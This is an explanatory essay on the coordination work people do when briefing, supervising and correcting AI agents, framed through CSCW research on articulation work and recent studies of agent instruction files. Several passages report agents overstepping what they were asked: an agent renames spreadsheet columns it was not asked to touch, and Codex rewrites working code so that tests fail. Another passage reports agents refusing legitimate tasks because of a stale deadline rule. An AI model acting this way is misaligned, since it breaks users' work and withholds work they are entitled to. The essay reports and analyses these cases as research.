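# When Working with an AI Agent Turns into Managing the Agent

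## What articulation work is and how it applies to a session with an agent

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as file editing, search or a command line. People who hand a task to an agent take on the extra work of briefing it, waiting for it, checking what it did and correcting it. Computer-supported cooperative work (CSCW), a research field that dates from the 1980s, studies how people work together and how computers can support them. CSCW researchers use the term "articulation work" for the similar effort that people put into working with each other. The term also fits work with agents fairly well, with some important exceptions.

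Suppose a housing researcher wants to combine forty monthly spreadsheets of rents into one table and make a chart. Doing it by hand would take her an afternoon. She asks an agent to do it, approves its request to run a script, and has a merged table a few minutes later. The day and month are swapped in half the rows because twenty of the files came from an American partner office, which she had not thought to mention. She points out the error. The agent fixes the dates but also tidies the column names, which breaks another workbook that refers to them by name. She tells it to restore the names. She then asks why it changed them, and it replies with an apology and four paragraphs of explanation. She tells it never to rename columns again. It offers to save that rule in a notes file and asks how to word it, and she answers. After fifty minutes, she has a correct table but no chart. Of the six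 messages she has typed, one asked for the table and chart, two corrected the output, and three were about the agent.

The whole exchange, from her first request to the agent's last action, is a session. Each of her messages, together with everything the agent does in response, is a turn. Merging the files and drawing the chart are task work, which directly advances the result she wants. The rest is meta-work, which is articulation work done with or for an AI agent. Her question about the column names began some self-referential talk, the part of meta-work in which user and agent discuss the agent's own conduct, reasoning or reliability. Even a capable new assistant could have made both mistakes.

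### From hospital wards to office software

The American sociologist Anselm Strauss developed the idea of articulation work with colleagues who were studying medical work in hospitals. In 1985 he called it "a kind of supra-type of work in any division of labor" and said it involves meshing three things: tasks with other tasks, including clusters and segments of a project; the efforts of individuals and departments; and people with the types of work and tasks that fall to them. He avoided the word "coordination" because he thought it had other connotations.

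In 1986, Elihu Gerson and Susan Leigh Star described articulation broadly as "all the tasks involved in assembling, scheduling, monitoring, and coordinating" the steps needed to produce something. More specifically, they saw its essence as "reconciling incommensurate assumptions and procedures in the absence of enforceable standards". The dates in the rent files are a small example, because there are two reasonable conventions for them and nothing in the files settles which one applies.

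Two years later, Strauss (1988), in *The Articulation of Project Work*, separated articulation work from the articulation process. Articulation work now meant "the specifics of putting together tasks, task sequences, task clusters", and also coordinating larger units such as subprojects, to keep work flowing. The articulation process is wider: "putting all the work elements together and keeping them together" at every level of an organization, which can include persuading a company president to back the project. A session with an agent consists mostly of articulation work, while a firm's decisions about who may use agents and who signs off on their output belong to the wider process.

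Kjeld Schmidt and Liam Bannon put articulation work at the centre of CSCW in a 1992 paper, *Taking CSCW Seriously*, which Schmidt (2011) reprinted in *Cooperative Work and Coordinative Practices*. They define it as "a set of activities required to manage the distributed nature of cooperative work". In their account, people do cooperative work when each relies on the quality and timeliness of what the others do. Merely sharing a resource does not count, since two people on a time-shared computer are only a nuisance to each other. People who depend on one another's work have to settle who does what, where and when, and fit their separate pieces of work together. Each worker given a task also becomes accountable for doing it by a certain time, in a certain way and to a certain standard. All this is "extraneous to the activities that contribute directly to fashioning the product", so cooperative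 work carries an overhead that individual work does not.

### Why surprises make the work grow

Gerson and Star argued that no plan or formal description of a system can be complete, because nobody can foresee everything that might happen when people carry it out. When something unforeseen happens, the people doing the work devise a local, temporary compromise. On this view, a plan reduces articulation work only to the extent that events follow it.

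Strauss uses a case from ordinary surgery to show how one missed task creates more work. After certain operations, patients have to cough up phlegm and breathe deeply at regular intervals, or they may develop a respiratory infection. The task is simple and the patient can do most of it, but it hurts, so the nurse has to coordinate it with the pain medication and schedule it for a time when the pain is not at its peak. The patient also has to understand why it matters. Staff prefer to explain this before the operation, because afterwards the patient is often too heavily medicated to take it in. If the nurse, under pressure from other tasks, forgets the explanation, the patient may resist coughing. Staff may then bring in medication, breathing machinery and a respiratory therapist, whose sessions the nurse has to align with the pain relief. The pain relief may be late because the nurse was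 with someone else, or the machine may fail. If an infection develops anyway, the physician has to change the treatment plan, which changes everybody's tasks again. By then the patient may also distrust the staff, and someone has to restore that trust.

Strauss and his colleagues called the bad end of such a sequence "a cumulative mess". In the case, a talk of a few minutes didn't happen. The trouble that followed had little to do with the size of that slip and came from the number of other tasks that depended on the talk. The housing researcher's session follows the same pattern at a much smaller scale. One unsaid sentence about the American files led to a repair, the repair introduced new column names, and the new names reached a workbook unrelated to the request.

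### Why it goes unseen

People overlook articulation work partly because most hospital projects do not end in a mess. Strauss gives the example of a hip replacement, a complicated operation that surgical teams have performed thousands of times. If it goes as expected, neither staff nor patient complains about a lack of coordination, and the coordination may seem automatic even to the people doing it. It relies on years of earlier training, negotiation and equipment development that nobody present has to think about. People notice the coordination only when something disrupts the operation, and then only for a while.

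Articulation work also tends to fall to people whose job titles do not mention it. Strauss distinguished explicit articulation work, which organizations assign to somebody, from the implicit kind, such as that done by the secretary on a research project. *Sorting Things Out*, Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star's book on classification, lists more examples in the passage *From Articulation Work to Categorical Work*, including head nurses, parents, homeless people and air traffic controllers, who all spend much of the day getting things "back on track".

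Organizations also overlook articulation work when they budget. In *Always Articulating*, Sawyer and Tapia (2006) define it more loosely as "work that enables other work", and note that an organization that has paid for a laptop easily forgets the time its owner spends finding cords, connections and passwords. They followed a trial that gave police and other justice officers in one Pennsylvania county mobile access to criminal records. Five participants used laptops for three months, then thirteen used handheld devices for another three. Setup was supposed to involve only inserting a modem card and loading some software. But many of the laptops already in the patrol cars had no room for the card, so some officers drove around with two laptops. The equipment also drained batteries that were already under strain, and officers carrying more than 25 pounds of gear had to find room for the handheld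 devices. Neither the vendors nor the administrators nor the officers had anticipated the extra work. Sawyer and Tapia concluded that articulation accumulates as organizations add tasks and technologies. The trial was tiny and the equipment has since improved a great deal, but the oversight it exposed is not specific to modems.

Articulation work is also easy to overlook in a session with an agent. The invoice shows a subscription and the project's history shows changed files, but neither records the ten minutes the user spent working out whether to believe the agent's account of its work.

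### A tool that removed coordination and created it

Software can take over part of articulation work, and CSCW researchers have put much effort into making it do so. An early field study, *Using a Configuration Management Tool to Coordinate Software Development* (Grinter, 1995), shows what tends to happen when it does. Grinter spent three and a half months in 1994 at a company that sold a configuration management tool, a program that stores every version of every file in a software project and records who is changing what. She observed the fourteen-person group that built the tool and used it for their own work, and conducted 20 longer interviews and 80 informal ones.

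The tool spared the developers much of the work of asking around. Each file had a timeline that showed who was working on it, so nobody had to ask thirteen colleagues. The stored history also helped when the company decided to change a name that appeared all over the product. An earlier name change had been logged as a single problem, with links to every file it had touched, and these links gave the developers most of the places to edit.

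Other work appeared in its place, and some of it came directly from the improvement. Older tools had locked a file while one person edited it, which kept changes apart but made everyone else wait. Newer tools let two people change the same file at once, and whoever finished last had to merge the two versions. This was easy unless both people had rewritten the same lines. Then a display of the differences was not enough, and they would sit down at one terminal and explain to each other what they had been trying to do. The developers disliked this so much that they avoided working in parallel when they could.

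The tool also required every change to be linked to a logged problem. The group that assigned problems met only every couple of days, so developers who finished early had nothing they could work on in the tool. They got round this by using administrator privileges to create problems and assign them to themselves. Managers liked this because it spared them the small cases. A few developers occasionally edited files marked as finished, even though colleagues relied on those files staying the same. Developers were also supposed to explain their changes in comment fields for whoever came later, but they did this properly only in quiet periods. Under deadline, they wrote so little that the comments were nearly meaningless to others.

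Grinter did not count hours, so we cannot tell from her study whether the tool saved time overall. The developers used it routinely and clearly found it worth having. They had also written it themselves, so beginners' confusion does not explain the merging sessions or the workarounds. Schmidt and Bannon, drawing on Gerson and Star, had already made the general point that plans, schedules and procedures reduce the complexity of articulation work but also need articulation work themselves. The rule in the housing researcher's notes file is such a procedure. It will save her a correction next time, but when she eventually wants a column renamed, she will have to remember that the rule exists.

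### Coordination overhead and the number of channels

Coordination overhead is the extra time and attention a job takes when it is shared rather than done by one competent person. Schmidt and Bannon thought it obvious that people put up with this overhead because they could not do the job alone. But a person working with an agent often could. The housing researcher could have merged the files herself in an afternoon, so that is the comparison for the fifty minutes she spent with the agent. If an agent needs enough managing, doing the job alone can take less time and attention, even when the agent is able to do it.

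The best-known account of how overhead grows comes from Fred Brooks, whose book *The Mythical Man-Month* deals with the management of large software projects. Brooks splits the burden of adding people into two parts. The first is training. Every worker has to learn the technology, the goals, the overall strategy and the plan, and since nobody can divide this learning up among the workers, its cost rises in proportion to their number. The second is communication between workers, and it rises faster. If each part of a task needs separate coordination with each other part, then each of *n* workers has *n* − 1 others to deal with. Multiplying the two counts every pair twice, so the number of channels is

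*n*(*n* − 1)/2.

Two workers have one channel, three have three, four have six. Grinter's fourteen developers would have had 91.

With one user and one agent, *n* = 2 and the formula gives a single channel. The formula counts channels but not how much traffic each one carries, so it cannot explain why the housing researcher's session went wrong, since all of her problems arose in one channel. Brooks's result therefore doesn't show that working with an agent must take a lot of effort. To judge that effort for a single agent, it is better to look at what the user has to say, read and repair, and how often.

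With several agents, the number of channels starts to matter, and it depends on how their tasks are related. If the tasks are unrelated, the user needs only a channel to each agent. If the agents all work on interlocking parts of one product, Brooks's condition holds for the whole group, including the user.

| Agents | Channels if the tasks are unrelated | Channels if every part depends on every other |
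|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 |
| 10 | 10 | 55 |

Of the fifteen channels in the third row, ten run between agents. These may need none of the user's attention as long as the agents exchange messages or share files without trouble. When the agents' pieces do not fit together, the user has to deal with the mismatch, despite having written none of them. Human teams have the same problem. Grinter's *Decomposition*, a later study of three software organizations, treats the reassembly of divided work as a form of articulation work in its own right. But the agent case is worse than the table suggests, because each worker added to a human team brings their own attention, while a user with five agents must handle five channels with the same attention as before.

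Training several agents, however, can take less work than training several people. Briefing a second human colleague takes about as long as briefing the first, but one written brief can serve ten agents with no extra typing, as long as they all need to know the same things.

### The parts of a session, and how an agent differs from a colleague

A session begins with a request. The agent then works through tool calls. In each one, the model writes an instruction in a fixed format, such as to open a file or run a script. A surrounding program executes the instruction and returns the output to the model, which then writes the next one. Some tool calls need the user's approval before they run. The result is what the agent produces, such as a table or a changed program, usually with a written account of what it did.

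The model works from its context, which is the text it can draw on at a given moment, including instructions, files and the conversation so far. The American partner office was in neither the context nor the common ground, which are easy to confuse. Common ground is what both parties know, and know that the other knows, at a given point in an exchange. If an agent has read a file without the user realizing it, the file's content is in the context but not in the common ground, and the user may explain at length something the agent already has. It is probably more common for the user to assume the agent has information it lacks. The user has worked with the rent files for years, so the fact about the dates feels like part of the files, and it doesn't occur to her that anyone opening them would lack it.

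People build common ground with a colleague over months, but much of what they build with an agent lasts only for the session. A human assistant who broke the other workbook on Monday will remember it on Tuesday. An agent starts a new session with whatever someone has written down for it, either saved notes or standing instructions, which are written rules and background that the agent reads at the start of every session. Brooks counted training as part of the work of adding a worker. With an agent, the user has to repeat that training each session or keep the notes accurate. In *From Articulation Work to Categorical Work*, Bowker and Star repeat a warning from Schmidt and Carla Simone that managing articulation work can itself become articulation work, and so on without end. Spending an afternoon reorganizing an agent's instruction files is an example.

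Accountability also differs between a worker and an agent. According to Schmidt and Bannon, a worker who receives a task becomes answerable for it. Strauss observed that delegated responsibility almost always comes with some discretion, and that someone else keeps the authority to monitor, assess and correct the work. An agent gets discretion, as the tidied column names show, but it has no job or reputation to lose, so it does not become answerable in any sense that would matter to it. The researcher is answerable if the published rent table is wrong. She can check less as she learns what the agent gets right, but she must still do some supervising however good the agent becomes, because she cannot pass on the blame.

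The third difference is that an agent can write much faster than a person. A colleague who writes a four-page memo spends an hour on it, which gives them a reason to ask whether anyone needs four pages. The developers Grinter studied cut their comments to almost nothing when time ran short. An agent can produce four pages in under a minute, but the reader still needs ten minutes to read them. The effort of writing limits how much people give each other to read, and an agent has no similar limit unless its makers or its user set one.

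### Whether "collaboration" is the right word

These differences raise the question of whether a theory of cooperation between people should apply to agents at all. In *Enough With "Human-AI Collaboration"*, Sarkar (2023) objects to the phrase in his title, which he found in over 2,250 papers by December 2022. He grants that researchers adopted it for a decent reason, to answer the fear that AI would replace people. His main objection concerns who gets the credit. Collaborating means labouring together, so he asks whose labour the AI contributes. With ordinary software, the programmers who make the tool and the person who uses it are each paid and credited. AI systems add a third party, the people who label the data from which the system learns. Sarkar cites Kenyan workers who earned under two dollars an hour labelling toxic text for the filters behind ChatGPT, some of whom suffered lasting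 psychological harm. He argues that calling the system a collaborator credits a machine with these people's work, and that human-AI collaboration is really collaboration among humans, "distanced and disguised".

He also argues from resemblance. Nobody says that a carpenter collaborates with a hammer, and he would use the word for an AI system only if it behaved like a human collaborator in all important respects. In 2023 he judged that it almost certainly did not, partly because language models learned from text alone. He expected that gap to narrow, and it has, now that models take in images and act on computers. The lack of accountability would support his case better today, because greater ability does not remove it.

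The argument about credit seems right, and it does not depend on how capable the systems are. But it establishes less than Sarkar wants. A writer could say "collaboration" and credit the data workers in the next sentence, and plenty of people call their phone a tool without thinking of the miners he also mentions. He accepts that a change of terms will not fix the underlying problems. Sarkar suspects that pride and professional interest lie behind the wish to set AI apart from other tools, and he may be right, but the difference that matters to a user is that an agent, unlike a hammer, adds the work of explaining things, such as which files came from America.

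But if he is right that an agent is a tool, one person working with an agent doesn't meet Schmidt and Bannon's definition of cooperative work, "multiple persons working together to produce a product or service". A strict reader would say that the user has nobody to articulate with. Sawyer and Tapia use the term less strictly, applying it even to replacing printer toner. Much of the analysis still applies to a tool, because the user still divides up the job, schedules the pieces, fits them together and gets them back on track after a surprise. The time this takes is still overhead and still easy to miss.

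The parts of articulation work that need a second party with its own interests do not apply to a session with an agent. The user and the agent are not mutually dependent, since the agent has no work of its own for which it relies on the user. Strauss counted matching tasks to workers' motivations among the basic processes of a project, but that does not apply either, nor does most of the negotiating and coercing he described. Common ground also becomes odd if the other side of the exchange is really a crowd of absent data workers, because the user cannot ask any of them what they meant.

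The housing researcher's question about the column names can only add text to the agent's context, so it is useful only if that text improves what the agent does next. The same question might have eased tension with a colleague, or made the colleague more careful next month.

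## Telling the agent what it needs to know

The best time to give an agent useful information is usually before it starts work. To do that, the user has to work out what information the agent lacks and put it into words, and neither is easy.

### How an unstated fact comes back as a correction

The housing researcher's opening message asked for one table and one chart. A complete brief would also have mentioned that the partner office writes dates with the month first, that another workbook depends on the column names, and what she wanted the chart to show. A human assistant in her office might have known about the partner from earlier correspondence and guessed from the other workbook that the names mattered, but the agent had only her message and the forty files.

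An agent still has to produce something when its brief leaves out information it needs. To merge the files, its script had to read "04/01/2025" as either 4 January or 1 April, and it read every file the same way. The finished table didn't show that this was a choice. A more careful agent might have noticed that a file named for April held rents dated 4 January, which would have spared her the explanation. But it could not have learned about the other workbook from the forty files, however carefully it checked them.

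The missing sentence would have taken her ten seconds to type. Without it, she had to notice that some dates looked wrong, trace them to the American files and explain the convention, and the agent had to redo the merge. If she hadn't noticed, the chart would have been wrong. Underspecified requests cause a good deal of the friction in sessions. The agent can prevent some of it by asking a question at the right time, but the user still has to supply the answer.

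Stating everything in advance would not have worked either, because the facts about forty spreadsheets are endless and most of them don't affect a merge. She would have had to know which facts the agent would get wrong.

### Mundane and productive articulation

Some of this explaining is worth doing for its own sake. Larsen-Ledet (2026), in *Generative AI at Work*, distinguishes two kinds of articulation in people's use of generative AI. Mundane articulation only makes the output fit the user and the circumstances, such as telling the system that a slide deck should follow the institution's template, or that "article" means an academic article and not a news article. Productive articulation also develops the user's own idea of the task. Writing a prompt can lead someone to a solution before the system replies, as sometimes happens when people explain a problem to a coworker or to a rubber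 duck on the desk.

Larsen-Ledet argues that generative AI will become a real asset at work only if it cuts the mundane part and leaves people free for the productive part. The paper is conceptual and has no data, so we can't learn from it how much of a typical briefing is mundane, but the distinction fits the rent files. The researcher learns nothing about rents from typing that the Americans put the month first. But if she has to say what the chart is for, she may realize that she wants to compare districts, not years, and that she needs medians.

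The line is harder to draw in other cases, including two from Larsen-Ledet. In the first, a user who wants to avoid a beginner's explanation has to state what they already know about a subject, which is tedious but also a good way to find gaps in their knowledge. In the second, a quality inspector who trained in biochemistry and also chairs the employee welfare committee asks for an email summarizing complaints about test equipment. The right email depends on which role the inspector is writing in and who will read it, so a system that automatically filled in even a seemingly mundane fact like a job title could get it wrong.

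Even typing out the date convention can be productive. While doing so, the researcher might start to wonder whether the American office also includes utilities in its rents, which would matter much more than the dates. A designer cannot see what she thinks as she types, and so cannot sort facts in advance into those that are productive to type out and those that are not. Larsen-Ledet also doubts that a general mapping is possible, and leaves open whether the two kinds are separate categories or ends of a spectrum.

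Repetition is easier to observe. Whatever a sentence did for the user's thinking the first time, it does very little the fifth time.

### The hidden work four academics recorded

Repetition is prominent in the most detailed first-hand account of this kind of work, *GenAI and me* (Boulus‑Rødje, Cranefield and colleagues, 2024). Four senior academics in Denmark and New Zealand studied themselves after each had begun using chatbots such as ChatGPT in their jobs. From August to November 2023 they kept notes on their conversations and reactions, reread their stored chats, and met every two weeks to compare notes and screenshots, a method called collaborative autoethnography.

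One paper sorts its authors' experience with a chatbot into five stages: playing around, infatuation, committing, frustration, and "enlightenment and readjustment". During infatuation, one author rewrote a paper late at night with the chatbot standing in for a co-author who had dropped out of contact. Another committed by paying for a subscription. Frustration came once they expected more. One asked in Danish for a summary of a Danish document and got it in English. After a complaint, the chatbot apologized and switched to Danish, but later in the same conversation it went back to English, leading to another complaint and apology. The summaries were also too short, so this author ended up requesting them one subsection at a time and checking each closely. By the last stage, the authors had learned to routinely give the chatbot short sections.

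Boulus‑Rødje and colleagues name three kinds of hidden work in using a chatbot. Articulation work included learning to write prompts, supplying background and cutting tasks into pieces small enough to monitor. Relationship work meant keeping up a satisfactory working relationship with the chatbot, mostly by adjusting their own expectations. Identity work meant reconciling their use of the chatbot with their idea of what an academic does. All four decided against using it to grade students, and one called it a "secret helper", partly out of guilt. In the frustration stage, they felt they had become the chatbot's secretary.

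The study's four participants are not a representative sample, since they study technology for a living and describe themselves as open-minded and curious. They also wrote both the notes and the analysis. They expect the three kinds of work to generalize better than the stages do. The study also predates present agents. Its participants used chatbots, not systems that search a user's files and run programs over many steps. An agent today would be much less likely to need telling twice that a Danish speaker wants Danish. The finding that people have to learn by trial and error what they need to say will probably last longer.

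### Losing context that the user has already given

More recent interviews suggest that telling an agent something once may not be enough. For *Feedback by Design*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people for half an hour each about their conversations with AI systems. Eleven were experienced users from technology companies and universities. The other five, who included schoolteachers and retired people, had rarely used such systems for complex tasks. When asked what goes wrong, 10 of the 16 named loss of context, the most common answer. One said the system "really just forgets what the initial goal of this whole conversation was". Another described spending hours supplying the right context.

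Unlike the housing researcher, these users had supplied the relevant information, but the system stopped acting on it. Some responded by putting more detail in the first message, others by giving the system the task one step at a time. When that failed, they often started a new conversation, which clears away the misunderstanding but means the user has to brief the system again.

From the interviews, Sharma and colleagues derived four barriers that keep people from giving useful feedback, each with a side for the system and a side for the user:

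- **Common ground:** the system drifts from the goal, and the user gives up on steering it.
- **Verifiability:** the system makes things up, and the user stops checking.
- **Communication:** the system rarely asks what the user meant, and the user cannot put the problem into words.
- **Informativeness:** the system does too much or too little, and the user explains too little.

In a second study, 20 people did tasks with ordinary ChatGPT and with a version that had six aids aimed at these barriers. With the aids, they gave more frequent and better feedback. The 10 in 16 figure is the number of people who remembered a problem, so it doesn't give the share of conversations in which context was lost.

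The communication barrier affects briefing as much as feedback. "Sometimes I know what I want semantically, but I can't phrase it," one participant said. Another held back from commenting because they were still learning from the system's answers. Someone in that position can't write a full brief at the start, because they find out what they want partly by seeing what the system produces.

An AI system that can retrieve an old fact may still need help using it. In *Matched Starts, Divergent Objects*, Çögenli (2026) worked with two AI systems to analyse the record of a non-technical founder who had designed a mobile app with an AI assistant over five conversations and 843 turns. Both analyses shifted from what the assistant could recall to whether the project's accumulated material was still usable. One called the founder's effort to keep it usable "continuity labour". The study is one researcher's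 reading of one project and does not measure the time this effort took.

### Briefing stored in a file

Users can avoid repeating the same briefing by writing it down once. Programmers do this with a text file in the project's repository, the folder that holds its code and history. Most agents look for a file named AGENTS.md, while Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, traditionally reads one named CLAUDE.md. More than 60,000 public repositories have such files. The files typically contain commands for building and testing the program, coding conventions and an overview of the project.

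Text can also reach the agent in other ways. Giampieri (2026), in *Cortex*, describes two that Claude Code offers besides the main file. A rule can be tied to certain files, and the software adds it to the context whenever the agent opens one of them. A skill is a longer guide. The agent at first sees only a short description of it and must decide whether to open the rest. Many agents also keep notes, usually called memory. The housing researcher's rule about column names could go in any of these places.

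A stored briefing works very well for mundane articulation, since users gain nothing from retyping details such as the date convention. It can't replace productive articulation, which is valuable because of the thinking the user does while explaining.

### What the files do for success and cost

Four experiments from 2026 compared coding agents with and without stored instructions. *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (Lulla, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, make 124 small changes from ten repositories, each with and without the AGENTS.md file. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 300 tasks from popular repositories, using files the agents had generated, and on 138 tasks from lesser-known repositories whose developers had already written such files. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) compared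 Claude Code and Codex on up to 17 tasks in 288 runs. Giampieri (2026) built a small artificial repository with its own conventions and tested rules and skills that a program had derived from a simulated developer's corrections.

| Experiment | Change in success with stored instructions | Change in time or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Lulla and colleagues | Not measured | Median time down 28.6%; median output text down 16.6%; median total text processed about the same |
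| Gloaguen and colleagues, files generated by agents | Down 0.5 and 2 points on the two sets of tasks, neither significant | Cost up 20% and 23% |
| Gloaguen and colleagues, files written by developers | Up 2.4 points, not significant | Cost up by at most 19% |
| Khatri, full file | Claude Code from 53.3% to 55.6%; Codex from 58.8% to 56.9% | No consistent change |
| Giampieri, tasks on the project's own conventions | Up 55 points with a weak model | No extra text loaded on every turn |

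Results in the middle rows did not improve even though agents followed the files. Gloaguen and colleagues found that agents used one installation tool 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it, and almost never otherwise. With a file present, agents also ran more tests and searched more of the code, which accounts for the extra cost. The overviews did not help them reach the relevant files in fewer steps. An agent can see a project's layout for itself, so describing it adds little.

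Khatri looked at tasks that agents had narrowly failed and concluded that the agents lacked skill, not knowledge. In one task, the agent should have renewed a login token before it expired, but instead wrote code that retried after a failure. A lack of skill seems a plausible reason why a file would not help, but the experiment was small. Khatri calculated that it would have detected a difference as large as 30 points only 57% of the time.

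The results on time and cost disagree, and nobody has fully explained why. Lulla and colleagues used only changes of up to 100 lines, and they looked over 50 of the agent's outputs but did not otherwise test whether its code worked. One repository in Khatri's experiment suggests how a file might save time. Its instructions included a warning that the full set of tests takes more than twenty minutes. With the warning, Claude Code ran the full set 2.4 times per task on average instead of 3.7, and finished about 24% sooner. This result comes from five tasks and an analysis Khatri had not planned in advance.

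Giampieri got a much larger effect because the tasks depended on conventions a competent programmer could not guess. One convention required code to read the current time only through the project's own clock module. Code that breaks this rule still runs, and the weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, often broke it. The stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5, already followed most of the conventions. One set of instructions raised Haiku 4.5's success by 66.7 points but Sonnet 5's by only 5.6, which could be chance. How the agent received the instructions also mattered. Most of the benefit came from rules that loaded automatically. In 198 attempts where skills were available, the agent never opened one, even though their descriptions were visible on every turn.

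A stored instruction helps when the agent would otherwise get something wrong, could not have found the information by looking, and has the instruction in its context. The instruction about American dates meets the first condition, but it would fail the second if the agent compared the dates with the file names.

None of these experiments counted the corrections that a file prevented, which is what a user would most like to know. The agents did the scored tasks without a person present. A program would usually still pass its automated tests after an agent had tidied some names, so a file might spare its owner from correcting such changes every day without affecting the success rate. Whether stored instructions reduce meta-work overall is still unknown, and depends partly on how much work the files themselves create.

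### Keeping the file short, consistent and true

People add to these files much more readily than they cut them. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) tracks six weeks of its author's own files for three agents that helped with job applications, language study and paperwork. The main file grew from 916 words to 3,543 in two weeks, because every repeatable mistake had to produce a new rule or an automated check. Much of the text then moved into other files because the main file's length was limited. Two days after the whole collection peaked at about 17,400 words, the author cut it by about a third, but it immediately began growing again and reached about 15,000 words by the end of the six weeks.

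The most common complaint about such files is their length, but there is less evidence that length does harm than the complaints suggest. In *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files*, dos Santos, Costa and colleagues (2026) examined the files of 100 popular repositories and found 42 with 200 lines or more, the longest with 1,477. Anthropic recommends staying under 200 lines, saying that agents follow longer files less reliably. But Gloaguen and colleagues found no significant effect of length on success. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi also cites an experiment across 1,650 sessions in which neither length nor conflicting instructions significantly affected how well agents followed instructions. A long file still costs money to process, and its owner has to read it to keep it correct.

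Long files also leave more room for contradictions. Dos Santos and colleagues confirmed conflicting instructions in 16 of the 100 files. One file gave two different folders for new components, so an agent could not follow both instructions. Anthropic warns that its model may pick one of two conflicting rules arbitrarily. The agent's behaviour then changes from session to session, and the user may not suspect the file.

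Outdated instructions have the clearest measured effect. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) tested Claude Code and Codex on 40 small projects, built so that the instruction file specified one convention and all the existing code used another. Over 160 runs, 90.1% of the agents' choices followed the outdated file. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs but mostly followed the file anyway. Codex rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's tests then failed in 17 of those 20.

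Xu and Wu attribute this to how text reaches the model. The file arrives as an instruction and the code as tool output, which developers train models to rank lower so that text hidden in a web page cannot take control of an agent. Adding one sentence to the user's instructions, telling the agent to follow existing code when it disagrees with the documentation, raised the share of choices that followed the code from 4.2% to 91.4%. The fix is easy, but the experiment covered only cases in which the file was out of date. A team that has documented a new convention before changing its old code would want the agent to follow the file.

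Agents can help with some of the upkeep. In Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's collection, a single audit by Claude Sonnet 5.5 found about half of the 47 statements that were known to be out of date, and nearly everything it flagged was a real error. Some rules were also no longer useful. When the author removed a rule about checking the newest log entry first and replayed the task that had prompted the rule, the newer model read the newest entry anyway in all three runs. Another rule required agents to put off inessential work when a deadline was near. During the replays, agents treated old deadlines as imminent and refused several of the author's tasks.

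The housing researcher's notes file could cause both kinds of trouble. Her ban on renaming columns is a rule, which holds until she changes her mind. The line about American dates is a description, so it stays true only while the partner office keeps writing dates that way. If the office starts putting the day first, an agent that trusts the line over the files will misread the dates, which is the mistake she wrote the line to prevent.

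## Approving, waiting for and checking the agent

After briefing the agent, the user has to answer its requests for permission, decide whether to watch it, check its output and deal with any problems. Engineers call this kind of job supervisory control and have studied it for decades among people who oversee autopilots and industrial robots.

### The supervision cycle

The engineer Thomas Sheridan divided supervisory control into five stages. The supervisor plans the work, teaches the machine by turning the plan into commands, monitors it, intervenes when something goes wrong, and learns from the outcome. Intervening leads back to teaching, and learning leads back to planning. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) adapted this account into a seven-stage framework for coding agents. To build it, they watched 19 experienced developers work for about 40 minutes each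 on tasks from their own projects, using their usual agents, and then asked each one to draw a diagram of how they supervise.

| Stage | What the user does | What comes next |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Sets the goal, limits and approach | Monitor or wait |
| Monitor | Watches the agent work | Wait or review; back to plan if the approach is wrong |
| Wait | Does something else while the agent works | Monitor or review |
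| Review | Checks the finished work | Teach, manual fix, update assets or a new task |
| Teach | Tells the agent what to change | Monitor or wait |
| Manual fix | Makes the correction by hand | Review |
| Update assets | Saves lessons in files for later sessions | The next plan |

The changes to Sheridan's stages reflect what agents can do. In his version, the supervisor has to translate a plan into commands, but an agent can act on the plan as written. One developer said that "the planning itself was the teaching", so Teach now covers only corrections. Waiting became a stage because agents can run for long periods without input. One developer used the time to plan a different job, and another watched YouTube. Sheridan counted checking as part of monitoring, but these developers treated checking the finished work as a separate task.

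Approval can happen at two points, but it isn't a separate stage. The user may approve a plan before the work starts, and many agents also stop during the work to ask permission for a single action, such as running a command.

Developers repeat some stages. They revise a plan several times before handing it over, often asking the agent to find gaps in it, and they check a result in several ways, such as running the tests and then trying the feature by hand. The longest loop goes from review to teaching, through monitoring or waiting, and back to review until the developer is satisfied. The housing researcher went through it twice, once for the dates and once for the column names. Each round can introduce a new fault, as her first correction did. A developer on Reddit described this as "scope drift over long sessions", in which an agent builds on its own earlier assumptions from one fix to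 the next.

Park and colleagues studied 102 Reddit threads to see how developers handle these demands. Many put more effort into planning, by listing things the agent must not do, naming the files it could change, or writing a one-line definition of "done". Some reported that with a tight plan they could stop watching the agent, or that it finished the job in a single pass. Others had a second agent review the first one's work. The researchers did not measure whether any of this reduced later correction, and they leave that question open. They also showed the 19 developers Sheridan's stages before asking for the diagrams, which may have influenced what people drew.

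Users also still make most of the planning decisions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. A model read the transcripts and assigned each meaningful decision to the user or the agent. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Most of what users review therefore results from the agent's choices, and they have a lot to review, since the agent wrote an average of 2,400 words per turn.

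### Less work, but harder to supervise

In August and September 2026, Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed developers who use coding agents (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). They recruited through social media, referrals and Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies. Of 583 submissions, they kept 203 after removing incomplete, duplicate, rushed and suspicious ones. Nearly two thirds of the respondents lived in the United States, and the rest lived in 24 other countries. Half used agents daily.

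Of these developers, 83% agreed that agents had reduced their workload, and 72% that agents had reduced the mental effort their tasks required. But 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely mentally demanding. These were often the same people. Half of all respondents, 101 of the 203, both reported a lighter workload and found at least five of the activities that demanding. They most often gave this rating to:

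- making sense of code that was not their own and judging it (59%)
- keeping up with what had changed in different files, sessions or agents' work (58%)
- coping with doubt about whether the output was right and nothing was missing (57%)

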